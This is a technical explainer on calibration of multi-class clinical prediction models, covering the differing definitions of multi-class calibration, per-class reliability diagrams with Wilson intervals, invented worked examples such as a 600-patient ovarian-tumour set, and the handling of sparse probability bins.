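# Calibration failures in multi-class clinical classifiers: finding and repairing them class by class

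## What calibration means when there are more than two outcomes

A multi-class clinical classifier uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of each of several mutually exclusive diagnoses or outcomes. An ovarian tumour, for instance, may be benign, borderline, invasive or metastatic. Gehringer, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models*, advise modellers to keep such categories separate when clinicians manage them differently, rather than combining them into benign and malignant. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often each outcome occurs. Among patients given a 30% probability of an outcome, about 30% should have it.

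The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. A single forecast of 45% can be followed by rain or a dry day without being wrong, so only a group of forecasts can show an error. When there are two outcomes, one probability describes each forecast, and forecasts can be grouped by that probability. A model with three or more outcomes gives each patient several probabilities. One can group patients by any one of these or by all of them together, and a model can be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

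For $K$ possible classes, the classifier returns a vector $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ whose entries are nonnegative and sum to one. Most such models compute an unbounded score for each class, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Softmax ensures that the outputs have the form of probabilities, but not that they match real frequencies.

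### Ranking patients and getting the frequencies right

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities of an outcome to patients who have it than to those who do not. For a yes/no outcome, the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random patient without it. If predicted risks match observed frequencies, halving them all makes them badly wrong but leaves the AUC unchanged.

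A model with several classes can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, tested a model called M4 on women whose pregnancy did not show on ultrasound. M4 gives probabilities for a failed pregnancy, a pregnancy in the womb and an ectopic one. They measured discrimination with the polytomous discrimination index. For sets of one patient from each class, the index measures how often the patient from a given class has the highest predicted probability for that class. With three classes, guessing scores one third. M4 scored 0.87 on 1,422 later patients at the hospital that developed it and 0.80 on 873 patients elsewhere, which is very good, but its calibration was poor in both groups.

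Clinicians need calibrated probabilities because they treat when a predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Let $H$ be the harm of treating someone without the disease and $B$ the benefit of treating someone with it. Treating a patient whose probability of disease is $p$ has a net expected benefit when $pB > (1-p)H$, so the threshold $t$ satisfies $t/(1-t) = H/B$. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, give the example of a threshold of 0.2. Its odds are 1 to 4, so it implies that the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of four needless ones. This reasoning assumes that $p$ matches how often the disease occurs. If only 10% of patients with a predicted probability of 0.2 have the disease, the clinic treats nine of them needlessly for each one it treats correctly, rather than the four it had accepted.

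*Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in BMC Medicine, describes the practical effect of miscalibration. Researchers compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

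A clinic may use several thresholds when there are several outcomes. In the pregnancy case, a predicted failed pregnancy leads to a urine test after two weeks, a predicted pregnancy in the womb to a repeat scan after one week, and a predicted ectopic pregnancy to a scan and blood test after two days. Missing an ectopic pregnancy is dangerous, so a clinic may set a low threshold for that pathway. It then relies on small predicted probabilities for a class that the model may rarely rank first.

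Calibration alone is not enough, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell patients apart. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the overall class proportions for every patient.

### Three definitions

*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) compares three definitions of multi-class calibration, and most later work on the topic uses some version of them. Below, $Y$ is the patient's true class.

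Confidence calibration looks only at the class the model ranks first, $\hat{Y}$, and at the probability it gives that class, which is the confidence. Among patients with the same confidence $c$, the top-ranked class should be right that often:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \max_i p_i = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Class-wise calibration treats each class in turn as a yes/no outcome against all the others together (one-vs-rest). Among patients given probability $s$ for class $i$, a fraction $s$ should have it:

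$$P(Y = i \mid p_i = s) = s \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every } s.$$

Joint calibration groups patients by the whole vector. Among patients who all received $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, the classes should occur in exactly those proportions:

$$P(Y = i \mid p = q) = q_i \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every vector } q.$$

The names vary a good deal between papers.

| Notion | Patients grouped by | Other names |
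|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Highest probability, whichever class it belongs to | Top-label calibration |
| Class-wise calibration | Probability of one class, for each class in turn | Marginal calibration |
| Joint calibration | The whole vector | Multiclass, full, canonical, strong or auto-calibration |

Two of these synonyms have more than one meaning. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) notes that "top-label calibration" has also been used for a stricter condition, which groups patients by both confidence and top-ranked class. This condition needs a separate diagram for each class, while confidence calibration needs only one. "Strong calibration" has a different meaning in medical statistics, as explained below.

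Joint calibration implies both class-wise and confidence calibration. If class $i$ occurs with frequency $s$ in every group of patients who share a vector with $s$ in position $i$, it also occurs with frequency $s$ when those groups are pooled. The same argument works for the highest entry. Class-wise calibration does not strictly imply confidence calibration, although *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) ranks confidence calibration as the weakest of the three, class-wise as intermediate and joint as the strongest.

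Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample in which the probabilities for each class are calibrated but the highest probabilities are not. It has forty patients in four groups of ten. The first group gets probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and has 4, 2 and 4 patients in the three classes. The second gets (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with outcomes 3, 4, 3; the third gets (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) with outcomes 5, 5, 0; and the fourth gets (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) with outcomes 2, 7, 1. Class 1 has probability 0.4 in the second and third groups, and 3 + 5 = 8 of those 20 patients have it. The other class probabilities match the outcomes in the same way. But the highest probability is 0.4 in the first and second groups, and the top-ranked class is right for only 4 + 3 = 7 of those 20 patients, or 35%.

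This can only happen at confidences of 0.5 or below. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always ranked first, so above that point each confidence group is the sum of the class groups, and class-wise calibration implies confidence calibration. Most data sets contain few patients for whom no class exceeds 0.5, but these may well be the patients a clinician most wants help with.

With two outcomes, class-wise and joint calibration are equivalent, because $p_2 = 1 - p_1$. Confidence calibration is not quite equivalent to them, although both Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues say it is. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 in 100 patients and is right for 90, and gives class 2 a probability of 0.8 in another 100 and is right for 70. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy (160 of 200), but its probabilities are miscalibrated for both classes.

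### Right about confidence, wrong about the classes

The same cancellation is easier to miss with three classes. In this invented example, a classifier predicts probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for 100 patients and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for another 100.

| Prediction | Patients | Class 1 observed | Class 2 observed | Class 3 observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 100 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

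The classifier's confidence is 0.6 for all 200 patients. Its top-ranked class is correct for 70 patients in the first row and 50 in the second, for a total of 120 out of 200, or 60%. A confidence diagram would show a single point on the diagonal.

The model underestimates the probability of class 1 in both rows. When it predicts 0.6, the observed frequency is 0.7, and when it predicts 0.3, the frequency is 0.4. It overestimates class 2 by 0.1 in both rows, and only its predictions for class 3 are correct. If class 1 were cancer and the clinic referred patients at a probability of 0.35, it would send home all 100 patients in the second row, although 40 of them have cancer.

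Trained models do show this pattern. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by one shared number, to a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. A test at the 1% level then did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017), but the same kind of test rejected class-wise calibration (p < 0.0001). The plots showed one class off in one direction in every bin and another class off in the opposite direction, which a single shared number cannot correct.

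Pooling can hide errors in other ways too. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which a medical note can carry many billing or diagnosis codes at once. They argue against the common practice of putting the predictions for all codes into one set of bins, because predictions that are too high for one code can offset predictions that are too low for another, making the pooled figure look fine. A good pooled figure therefore gives users no grounds for trusting the probability for a particular code.

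### Right about every class, wrong about the vector

Class-wise calibration can also miss errors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues built a model that passes both the confidence check and the class-wise check but fails the joint one. The invented example below follows the same design with simpler numbers. Its model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three classes in all six possible orders, and 100 patients get each order.

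| Prediction | Class 1 observed | Class 2 observed | Class 3 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 55 | 10 | 35 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 35 | 55 | 10 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 10 | 35 | 55 |

The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 in the first and fourth rows, and 65 + 55 = 120 of those 200 patients have it. It gives 0.3 in the third and fifth rows, where 25 + 35 = 60 of 200 have it, and 0.1 in the remaining two, where 20 of 200 do. The predictions for classes 2 and 3 match the observed frequencies in the same way, so all three class-specific diagrams lie on the diagonal. The top-ranked class is also right 60% of the time, but in every row the outcome frequencies differ from the predicted probabilities.

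A predicted probability of 0.3 for class 3 corresponds to a true frequency of 25% when class 2 has the highest predicted probability and 35% when class 1 does. Averaging a calibration error over the classes does not reveal this difference, since each class contributes an error of zero. Van Calster and colleagues (2017) note that multi-class calibration plots differ from two-class ones partly because patients with the same predicted risk for one category can have different observed proportions depending on their risks for the others.

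How much this mismatch matters depends on the decision. If the clinic refers every patient whose predicted probability of class 3 exceeds a threshold and considers nothing else, class-wise calibration makes the average risk at each predicted value correct, so the threshold corresponds to the intended risk on average. But a clinic that weighs two probabilities against each other, for example to decide on an operation that helps in class 3 and harms in class 2, relies on the probability vector, which is miscalibrated here even though each class is calibrated separately. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, makes a similar point about safety-critical uses, where the right action may depend on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences as well as on the most likely one.

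### The four levels used in medical statistics

Medical statisticians developed their own hierarchy of calibration levels, mostly for yes/no outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues (2016) define four levels, each of which implies the ones below it. Gehringer and colleagues extend the lower three to models with several outcomes.

| Level | Requirement for a yes/no outcome | Nearest multi-class notion |
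|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | The same, checked for each class |
| Weak | In addition, predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too modest (calibration intercept 0, slope 1) | The same, checked for each class |
| Moderate | Among patients with predicted risk $s$, a fraction $s$ have the event | Class-wise calibration |
| Strong | Predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values | Stricter than joint calibration |

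Class-wise calibration is the same as moderate calibration applied to each class one-vs-rest, and confidence calibration is moderate calibration for the yes/no event "the top-ranked class is correct".

The strong level confuses readers who move between the two literatures, because Lane and others list "strong" as a synonym for joint calibration. Joint calibration groups patients by their predicted probabilities, whereas strong calibration groups them by their predictor values. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same distinction between the risk among people with given predictors and the risk among people with given predictions. For example, a 40-year-old with one set of test results and a 70-year-old with another may receive the same vector of predicted probabilities. Joint calibration requires only that the vector be correct on average across both kinds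 of patient, while strong calibration requires it to be correct for each kind separately. A model that gives everyone the overall class proportions is jointly calibrated, but it is not strongly calibrated if any predictor carries information about the outcome.

Opinions differ on how strict a form of calibration to require. Machine-learning authors generally treat joint calibration as the proper meaning of the term. Silva Filho and colleagues open their survey by defining a well-calibrated classifier this way, and complain that readers often miss how much weaker confidence calibration is. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) calls joint calibration "perfect calibration".

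Van Calster and colleagues (2016) call strong calibration, the highest level in their hierarchy, utopian, and think that pursuing it does harm because it pushes developers towards complicated models that overfit. A strongly calibrated model would need the correct mathematical form, unbiased coefficients, properly modelled nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors, and no problems from measurement error. In their simulations, four predictors with three values each gave 81 kinds of patient. A correctly specified model developed on 10,000 patients and checked on another 10,000 still had visible errors for individual kinds, and these almost disappeared only with 10 million patients for development and another 10 million for checking. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration instead. They prove that a moderately calibrated model never leads to worse decisions than treating everybody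 or treating nobody, as measured by net benefit (true positives minus suitably weighted false positives), whereas a weakly calibrated model can.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the level that the statisticians reject is higher than the one that the machine-learning authors hold up as ideal. Joint calibration is attainable in principle but hard to check. Hegazy and colleagues note that the data needed to measure it grow exponentially with the number of classes, even under favourable assumptions. Even with three classes, cutting each probability into tenths gives ten bins for a single class but divides the space of possible vectors into 100 cells, so a test set of 600 patients would average six per cell. For most clinical evaluations, class-wise calibration is the strictest level that the data can test with any precision, and it is also the level at which most treatment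 thresholds operate.

### Overconfidence and overestimation

People use these two words loosely, often for the same thing, but they name different errors with different remedies.

A model overestimates a class when its predictions for that class are too high on average. Suppose it gives 100 patients a probability of 0.7 and another 100 a probability of 0.4, and the class occurs in 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. The average prediction is 0.55, but the overall frequency of the class is 0.45. Both predictions are too high, though the distance between them is exactly right on the log-odds scale.

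Overconfidence means that predictions are too extreme. Suppose a model predicts a class with probability 0.9 for one group of 100 patients and 0.1 for another 100, and the class occurs in 80 patients in the first group and 20 in the second. The average prediction and the overall frequency are both 0.5, so the model does not overestimate the class on average. However, its high predictions are too high and its low predictions are too low.

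Overestimation puts too many patients over the treatment threshold wherever it is set, whereas overconfidence can cause overtreatment or undertreatment, depending on the threshold. In the example just given, a clinic treating at 0.15 would leave the low group untreated although 20% of them have the disease, while a clinic treating at 0.85 would treat the high group although their real risk is only 80%. Because many clinical thresholds are low, overconfidence often leads to missed disease.

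A model's predicted risks can be both too high on average and too extreme. The *Calibration* article reports both errors in a model for obstructive coronary artery disease, checked on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

Each patient's probabilities sum to one, and each patient has exactly one outcome, so the average errors across the classes must sum to zero. A model that overestimates one class must therefore underestimate at least one other, as happened with classes 1 and 2 in the 200-patient example. However, a model can be overconfident about every class at once. A confidence diagram cannot distinguish these two errors, because the top-ranked probabilities are too high both when all the predictions are too extreme and when the model overestimates one class that it often ranks first.

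## Building a reliability diagram and a binned table for each class

A class-specific reliability diagram plots how often one class occurred against the probability the model gave it. The diagram shows the values in a binned calibration table, so it makes sense to build the table first. A model with three classes needs three tables and three diagrams, all made from the same patients' data.

### Preparing the data

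The predictions must come from patients the model did not train on. A flexible model can fit its training patients almost perfectly, which makes its probabilities look far better calibrated for them than for new patients.

A separate test set is the simplest source of held-out predictions. When data are scarce, cross-validation can replace it. The evaluator splits the patients into parts, trains on all parts but one, predicts for the remaining part, and repeats this until every patient has a prediction from a model that was not trained on their data. Maros, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for computer-assisted reporting*, did this with 206 CT reports of suspected stroke. Their classifiers predicted whether a report should have included a particular stroke score, and each calibration plot pooled the held-out predictions from five folds. Because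 those predictions come from five slightly different models, such a plot checks the training procedure rather than the exact model a hospital would install.

Each patient should have one row. Clinical data sets often hold several images or visits per patient, and predictions for the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, but the interval described below treats every row as independent. Suppose a bin holds four patients with ten images each, and three of the patients have the disease. Counting patients gives 3 of 4 and a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.95. Counting images gives 30 of 40 and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.86, although the bin still holds only four people. If the clinic will act on a combined prediction, such as the average over a patient's images, the row should contain that prediction. All of a patient's images must also be on the same side of the training-test split.

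The row then needs one probability column per class and the true diagnosis. Checking that the probabilities in each row add up to one immediately exposes a mislabelled or missing column. The evaluator uses the diagnosis to make a yes/no label for each class. A patient with a borderline tumour gets "no" for benign, "yes" for borderline and "no" for malignant. Each class is now a separate one-vs-rest problem with its own probability column and label.

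### Filling in the table

The next step is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, preferably before looking at the outcomes. Five bins of width 0.2 are enough for a first look, though other edges or smooth curves without bins are also possible. The bins also need a rule for values that fall exactly on an edge, because some models output many round numbers. Silva Filho and colleagues put such values in the lower bin, so 0.2 belongs to the first bin and 0.21 to the second.

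For each class and each bin, the table lists the number of patients $n$, the mean of their predicted probabilities for that class, the number $k$ who have the class, and the observed frequency $\hat{p} = k/n$. The last column is a 95% interval for the true frequency, because 3 of 4 and 300 of 400 give the same proportion but very different amounts of evidence.

Most textbooks give the Wald interval, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, which works badly in small bins. For 3 of 4 it runs from 0.33 to 1.17, and for 0 of 5 it has no width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its coverage is erratic and that the textbook rules about when it is safe are unreliable. For small samples they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

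The Wilson interval contains every true frequency $p_0$ that a 5% test would not reject given the data. That is, it contains every $p_0$ for which

$$|\hat{p} - p_0| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The Wald interval puts $\hat{p}$ in place of $p_0$ under the square root. Keeping $p_0$ there and solving the resulting quadratic gives the two limits:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

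*Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, lists two advantages of this formula: it works for nearly any combination of $n$ and $p$, and its lower limit cannot be negative. By symmetry, its upper limit cannot exceed one.

### The tables for 600 patients

In this invented example, a classifier estimates the probabilities of benign, borderline and malignant disease for each of 600 patients with an ovarian tumour. None of these patients' data was used in training. Pathology later finds 400 benign, 50 borderline and 150 malignant tumours.

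Benign:

| Predicted probability | Patients | Mean prediction | Observed cases | Observed frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 140 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 12 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 18 | 0.72 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 420 | 0.96 | 366 | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.90 |

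Borderline:

| Predicted probability | Patients | Mean prediction | Observed cases | Observed frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 575 | 0.02 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.96 |

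Malignant:

| Predicted probability | Patients | Mean prediction | Observed cases | Observed frequency | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 436 | 0.02 | 27 | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.32 to 0.81 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14 | 0.70 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 to 0.88 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 124 | 0.925 | 101 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

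A few sums will catch most programming mistakes. The patients in each table must total 600, since every patient appears once per table, and the observed cases must total 400 for benign, 50 for borderline and 150 for malignant. Multiplying each bin's mean prediction by its number of patients and adding the results gives about 431.8 for benign, 24.8 for borderline and 143.4 for malignant. These three totals add up to 600, as they must when each patient's probabilities sum to one.

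For the top benign bin, $\hat{p} = 366/420 = 0.871$ and $z^2/n = 3.84/420 = 0.0091$. The centre of the interval is $(0.871 + 0.0046)/1.0091 = 0.868$. The square root is 0.0165, so the half-width is $1.96 \times 0.0165/1.0091 = 0.032$ and the interval runs from 0.84 to 0.90. The mean prediction of 0.96 is well above it, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The borderline bin with 3 cases among 4 patients has $\hat{p} = 0.75$ and $z^2/n = 0.96$. Its centre is $(0.75 + 0.48)/1.96 = 0.63$, which is closer to one half than the observed frequency. The half-width is $1.96 \times 0.327/1.96 = 0.33$, so the interval is 0.30 to 0.95. These four patients are consistent with a true frequency of either 40% or 90%.

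Each 95% interval applies to one bin, and about one in twenty misses the true frequency. With fifteen bins, at least one interval could easily miss even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

The top benign bin is also worth breaking down by true class. Of its 420 patients, 366 had benign tumours, 28 borderline and 26 malignant. The one-vs-rest label combines the last two groups into 54 patients without a benign tumour, but a clinic would want to tell them apart.

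### Drawing the diagrams

Each class gets its own square panel, with both axes running from 0 to 1 and a diagonal line marking perfect agreement. Each point shows a bin's mean prediction on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis, with a vertical line through the point for the interval. The interval is usually asymmetric. If 3 of the 4 cases in a bin belong to the class, for example, it extends 0.45 below the point and 0.20 above, so plotting software needs the two distances separately.

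A point above the diagonal means the class occurred more often than the model predicted, so the model underestimated it. This is easy to get backwards. Kull and colleagues, for example, describe a class as overestimated even though its predicted probability was below its observed frequency in every bin.

A histogram of the predicted probabilities for that class goes under each panel. Making its bars narrower than the table's bins helps readers see where within a bin the predictions fall. *Peeking into a black box*, which checks a model built on the intensive-care database MIMIC-III, draws the distribution separately for patients with and without the outcome, which also gives some indication of how well the model discriminates between the two groups. In the borderline panel, a bar for 4 patients is invisible beside one for 575, so the panel needs either a logarithmic count axis or the counts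 written next to the points.

Some diagrams show the uncertainty around the diagonal instead. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced these "consistency bars", which show how far the points would stray if the predictions were reliable. Each run of the simulation draws patients at random with replacement, keeps their predicted probabilities, and uses those probabilities to simulate their outcomes. It then bins the results and records the frequency in each bin. After many runs, the middle 95% of the frequencies in each bin forms the bar. Unlike the Wilson interval, consistency bars account for differences between predictions within a bin and for variation in the number of patients in the bin from sample to sample. But anyone can recompute the Wilson interval from two numbers in the table, so I would treat it as the default for a published table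 and consistency bars as a useful addition to the plot.

With three classes, whole probability vectors can also be plotted in a triangle. Vaicenavicius and colleagues do this and draw arrows from the average prediction in each region to the observed frequencies. The 600-patient set would fill little of the triangle, because all but 51 patients have a predicted probability above 0.8 for one class, which puts their predictions near a corner.

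### What one pooled diagram would have shown

A confidence diagram of the same data uses only each patient's highest probability. Its top bin pools the top bins of the three tables, which hold 420 + 5 + 124 = 549 patients. Their mean confidence is 0.95, and the top-ranked class is right for 366 + 4 + 101 = 471 of them, or 86%. The next bin down holds 36 patients with a mean confidence of 0.71, and the classifier is right for 61% of them. The lower bins hold only 15 patients.

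The diagram would correctly show that the model's confidence is too high, but it would reveal nothing about the borderline class. Only 5 of the 549 patients in the top bin have borderline as their top-ranked class, so the bin's accuracy would be 85% if the model were wrong about all five and 86% if it were right about all five. The model gave 36 of the 50 patients with borderline tumours a borderline probability of 0.2 or less. Of these, 28 are in the top bin as confident benign predictions, where they count as errors but look the same as the 26 missed cancers.

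Published figures can differ in the same way. In *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) sorted virus particles for gene therapy into three classes by their cargo and drew a reliability diagram for each class from 310 validation samples. Before recalibration, the average gap between prediction and observed frequency was 0.023, 0.042 and 0.045 for the three classes. The overall gap, calculated by grouping samples by confidence, was 0.016, lower than for any single class.

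### A published example: forecasting Alzheimer's diagnoses

Bossa and Sahli (2023), in *A multidimensional ODE-based model of Alzheimer's disease progression*, drew both kinds of diagram for a clinical model that predicts whether a person is cognitively normal or has mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They used data from 1,255 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running North American study, all of whom had at least one spinal-fluid measurement. The model uses differential equations to forecast how two spinal-fluid proteins and three aspects of cognition change over time. It then uses ordered logistic regression to turn the forecast values, together with age and a genetic risk factor, into a probability for each diagnosis.

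To get predictions for people outside the training data, Bossa and Sahli left out one study site at a time. They fitted the model on all the other sites, gave it the first two years of data from each participant at the left-out site, and forecast the rest of the follow-up. Each later diagnostic assessment paired a predicted vector with an actual diagnosis. This is a tougher test than a random split because the model must work at a site that wasn't used to fit it.

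One panel shows a black curve for confidence and a coloured curve for each diagnosis, all with bins 0.2 wide. Bossa and Sahli note that wider bins reduce the uncertainty but also the resolution. The confidence curve starts at 0.4 because the highest of three probabilities can never be below one third. Beside this panel, a triangular plot shows where the predicted vectors fall, coloured by true diagnosis, and histograms show the predicted probability of dementia minus that of normal cognition.

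The shaded 95% bands come from a Beta-Binomial model. The model starts with a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution for the unknown frequency in a bin and updates it to Beta($a + k$, $b + n - k$) after observing $k$ cases among $n$ patients. The band covers the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Setting $a = b = 1/2$ gives the Jeffreys interval, and $a = b = 1$ treats all frequencies as equally likely before seeing the data. With $a = b = 1$, 3 cases among 4 patients give a band from 0.28 to 0.95, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

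The design has two weaknesses that a reader could copy by accident. Its rows are assessments rather than people, so one participant can contribute several similar outcomes, and the bands are probably too narrow as a result. The main text also gives no count for each bin. The triangular plot and histograms partly make up for this, but a reader still can't recompute a band or see which points depend on only a few assessments.

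### Construction errors

Plotting points at bin midpoints can hide miscalibration or make it appear where there is none. Silva Filho and colleagues give an extreme example with two bins. Four patients have a predicted probability of 0, and one of them is positive. Another four have a predicted probability of 1, and three of them are positive. The predictions are off by 0.25 in each group, but plotted at the midpoints of 0.25 and 0.75, both points lie exactly on the diagonal. A bin's midpoint can differ from its mean prediction by as much as half the bin width, which is why Lane also recommends using the mean prediction.

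In the 600-patient example, the lowest bin for the borderline class has a mean prediction of 0.02 and an observed frequency of 0.06, so the model underestimates the probability of that class there. Plotting the bin at its midpoint of 0.10 would put the point below the diagonal and suggest overestimation. Plotting the top benign bin at its midpoint would move it from 0.96 to 0.90, at the upper end of its interval, and remove most of the gap between predicted and observed frequency.

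Leaving out the counts is similarly misleading. Four of the five points in the borderline panel represent only 25 patients between them. The fifth, in the bottom left corner, represents the other 575 patients and most of the borderline tumours. Without the counts, the panel looks rather good because those four points are spread across the range and lie within 0.1 of the diagonal.

Software can also drop empty bins silently. The *calibration_curve* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns the observed frequency and mean prediction for each non-empty bin, but no counts. If a middle bin is empty, a line plot joins the points on either side and hides the gap. The remedy is to count the patients in each bin separately, keep a row with a zero for every empty bin, and break the line there. The function also assumes a yes/no outcome, so a three-class model needs a separate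 call for each class.

Patel, Salumets and Modhukur (2026), in *EMMA-STRAT*, used this function with ten equal bins to draw one-vs-rest curves for four molecular subtypes of endometrial cancer. The rarest subtype, POLE, had only 7 cases in one external cohort and 5 in the other. Its curve stops at a predicted probability of about 0.85, and Patel and colleagues rightly warn against claims about its calibration beyond that point. Even below it, twelve cases spread over so many bins provide very little evidence about calibration.

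In the same article, Patel and colleagues used temperature scaling and fitted its single parameter on their internal validation set. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.094 to 0.069 on that set, and from 0.143 to 0.052 on the two external cohorts combined. Only the external figures count as a test, because those cohorts played no part in the fitting. Reusing the internal set did not exaggerate the improvement in this case, and with a single parameter it could exaggerate it only slightly, but with more flexible methods it could do so much more. For example, replacing every prediction in a bin with that bin's observed frequency would put all the points exactly on the diagonal for the patients used to calculate the frequencies, however badly it worked for the next 600.

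## Choosing bins or smooth curves when few patients have middling probabilities

In the 600-patient example, only 40 patients have a benign probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and only 20 have a borderline probability in that range. Confident models produce few middling probabilities because they put most of their predictions close to 0 or 1. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) notes that neural networks typically do this, so one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins account for most of the measured calibration error. Middling probabilities are also scarce for rare classes, because most patients do not have the class and it takes strong evidence to raise a small probability even to a middling one.

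This produces sparse bins, which are probability ranges with too few patients for their observed frequencies to be informative. With four patients, the observed frequency can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the model is perfectly calibrated and all four patients have a predicted probability of 0.7, the plotted point is 0.19 from the diagonal on average, and at least 0.2 from it 59% of the time. With 400 patients, the average gap is about 0.02. In the borderline panel, the three middle points take up 60% of the horizontal axis but represent 3% of the patients, so the most prominent part of the plot is mostly noise.

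A bin needs about $n = 1.96^2 \, p(1-p)/m^2$ patients to estimate a frequency $p$ with a 95% margin of $\pm m$. At $p = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, that is 96 patients. The borderline bin from 0.4 to 0.6 holds only 6 of the 600 patients, or 1%, so the test set would need about 9,600 patients to put 96 in that bin. No choice of bins or curve can make up for the missing patients. The methods below differ in which other patients they combine with these few, and in how clearly they show the shortage.

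### Where to put the bin edges

The table shows what four binning schemes do to the borderline class.

| Scheme | Rule for the edges | Result for the borderline class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | Every bin spans 0.2 | 575 patients in the lowest bin, 4 to 10 in each of the others |
| Equal count | Every bin holds 60 patients | Nine bins below 0.2 and one from below 0.2 to above 0.8 |
| Merged | Neighbours join until each bin has at least 25 patients | One bin of 575 patients and one of 25 |
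| Log-odds | Edges equally spaced in log-odds | Several bins below 0.2, with the middle still sparse |

Equal-width bins are the usual choice. Their edges are the same for every class and study, which makes tables easy to compare, and the number of patients in each bin immediately shows any shortage. However, they fail in the way just described.

To make equal-count bins, the evaluator sorts the patients by predicted probability and cuts the list into groups of the same size. One clear advantage of these bins is that conclusions depend less on how many the evaluator picks. When Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods using between 10 and 50 bins, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins.

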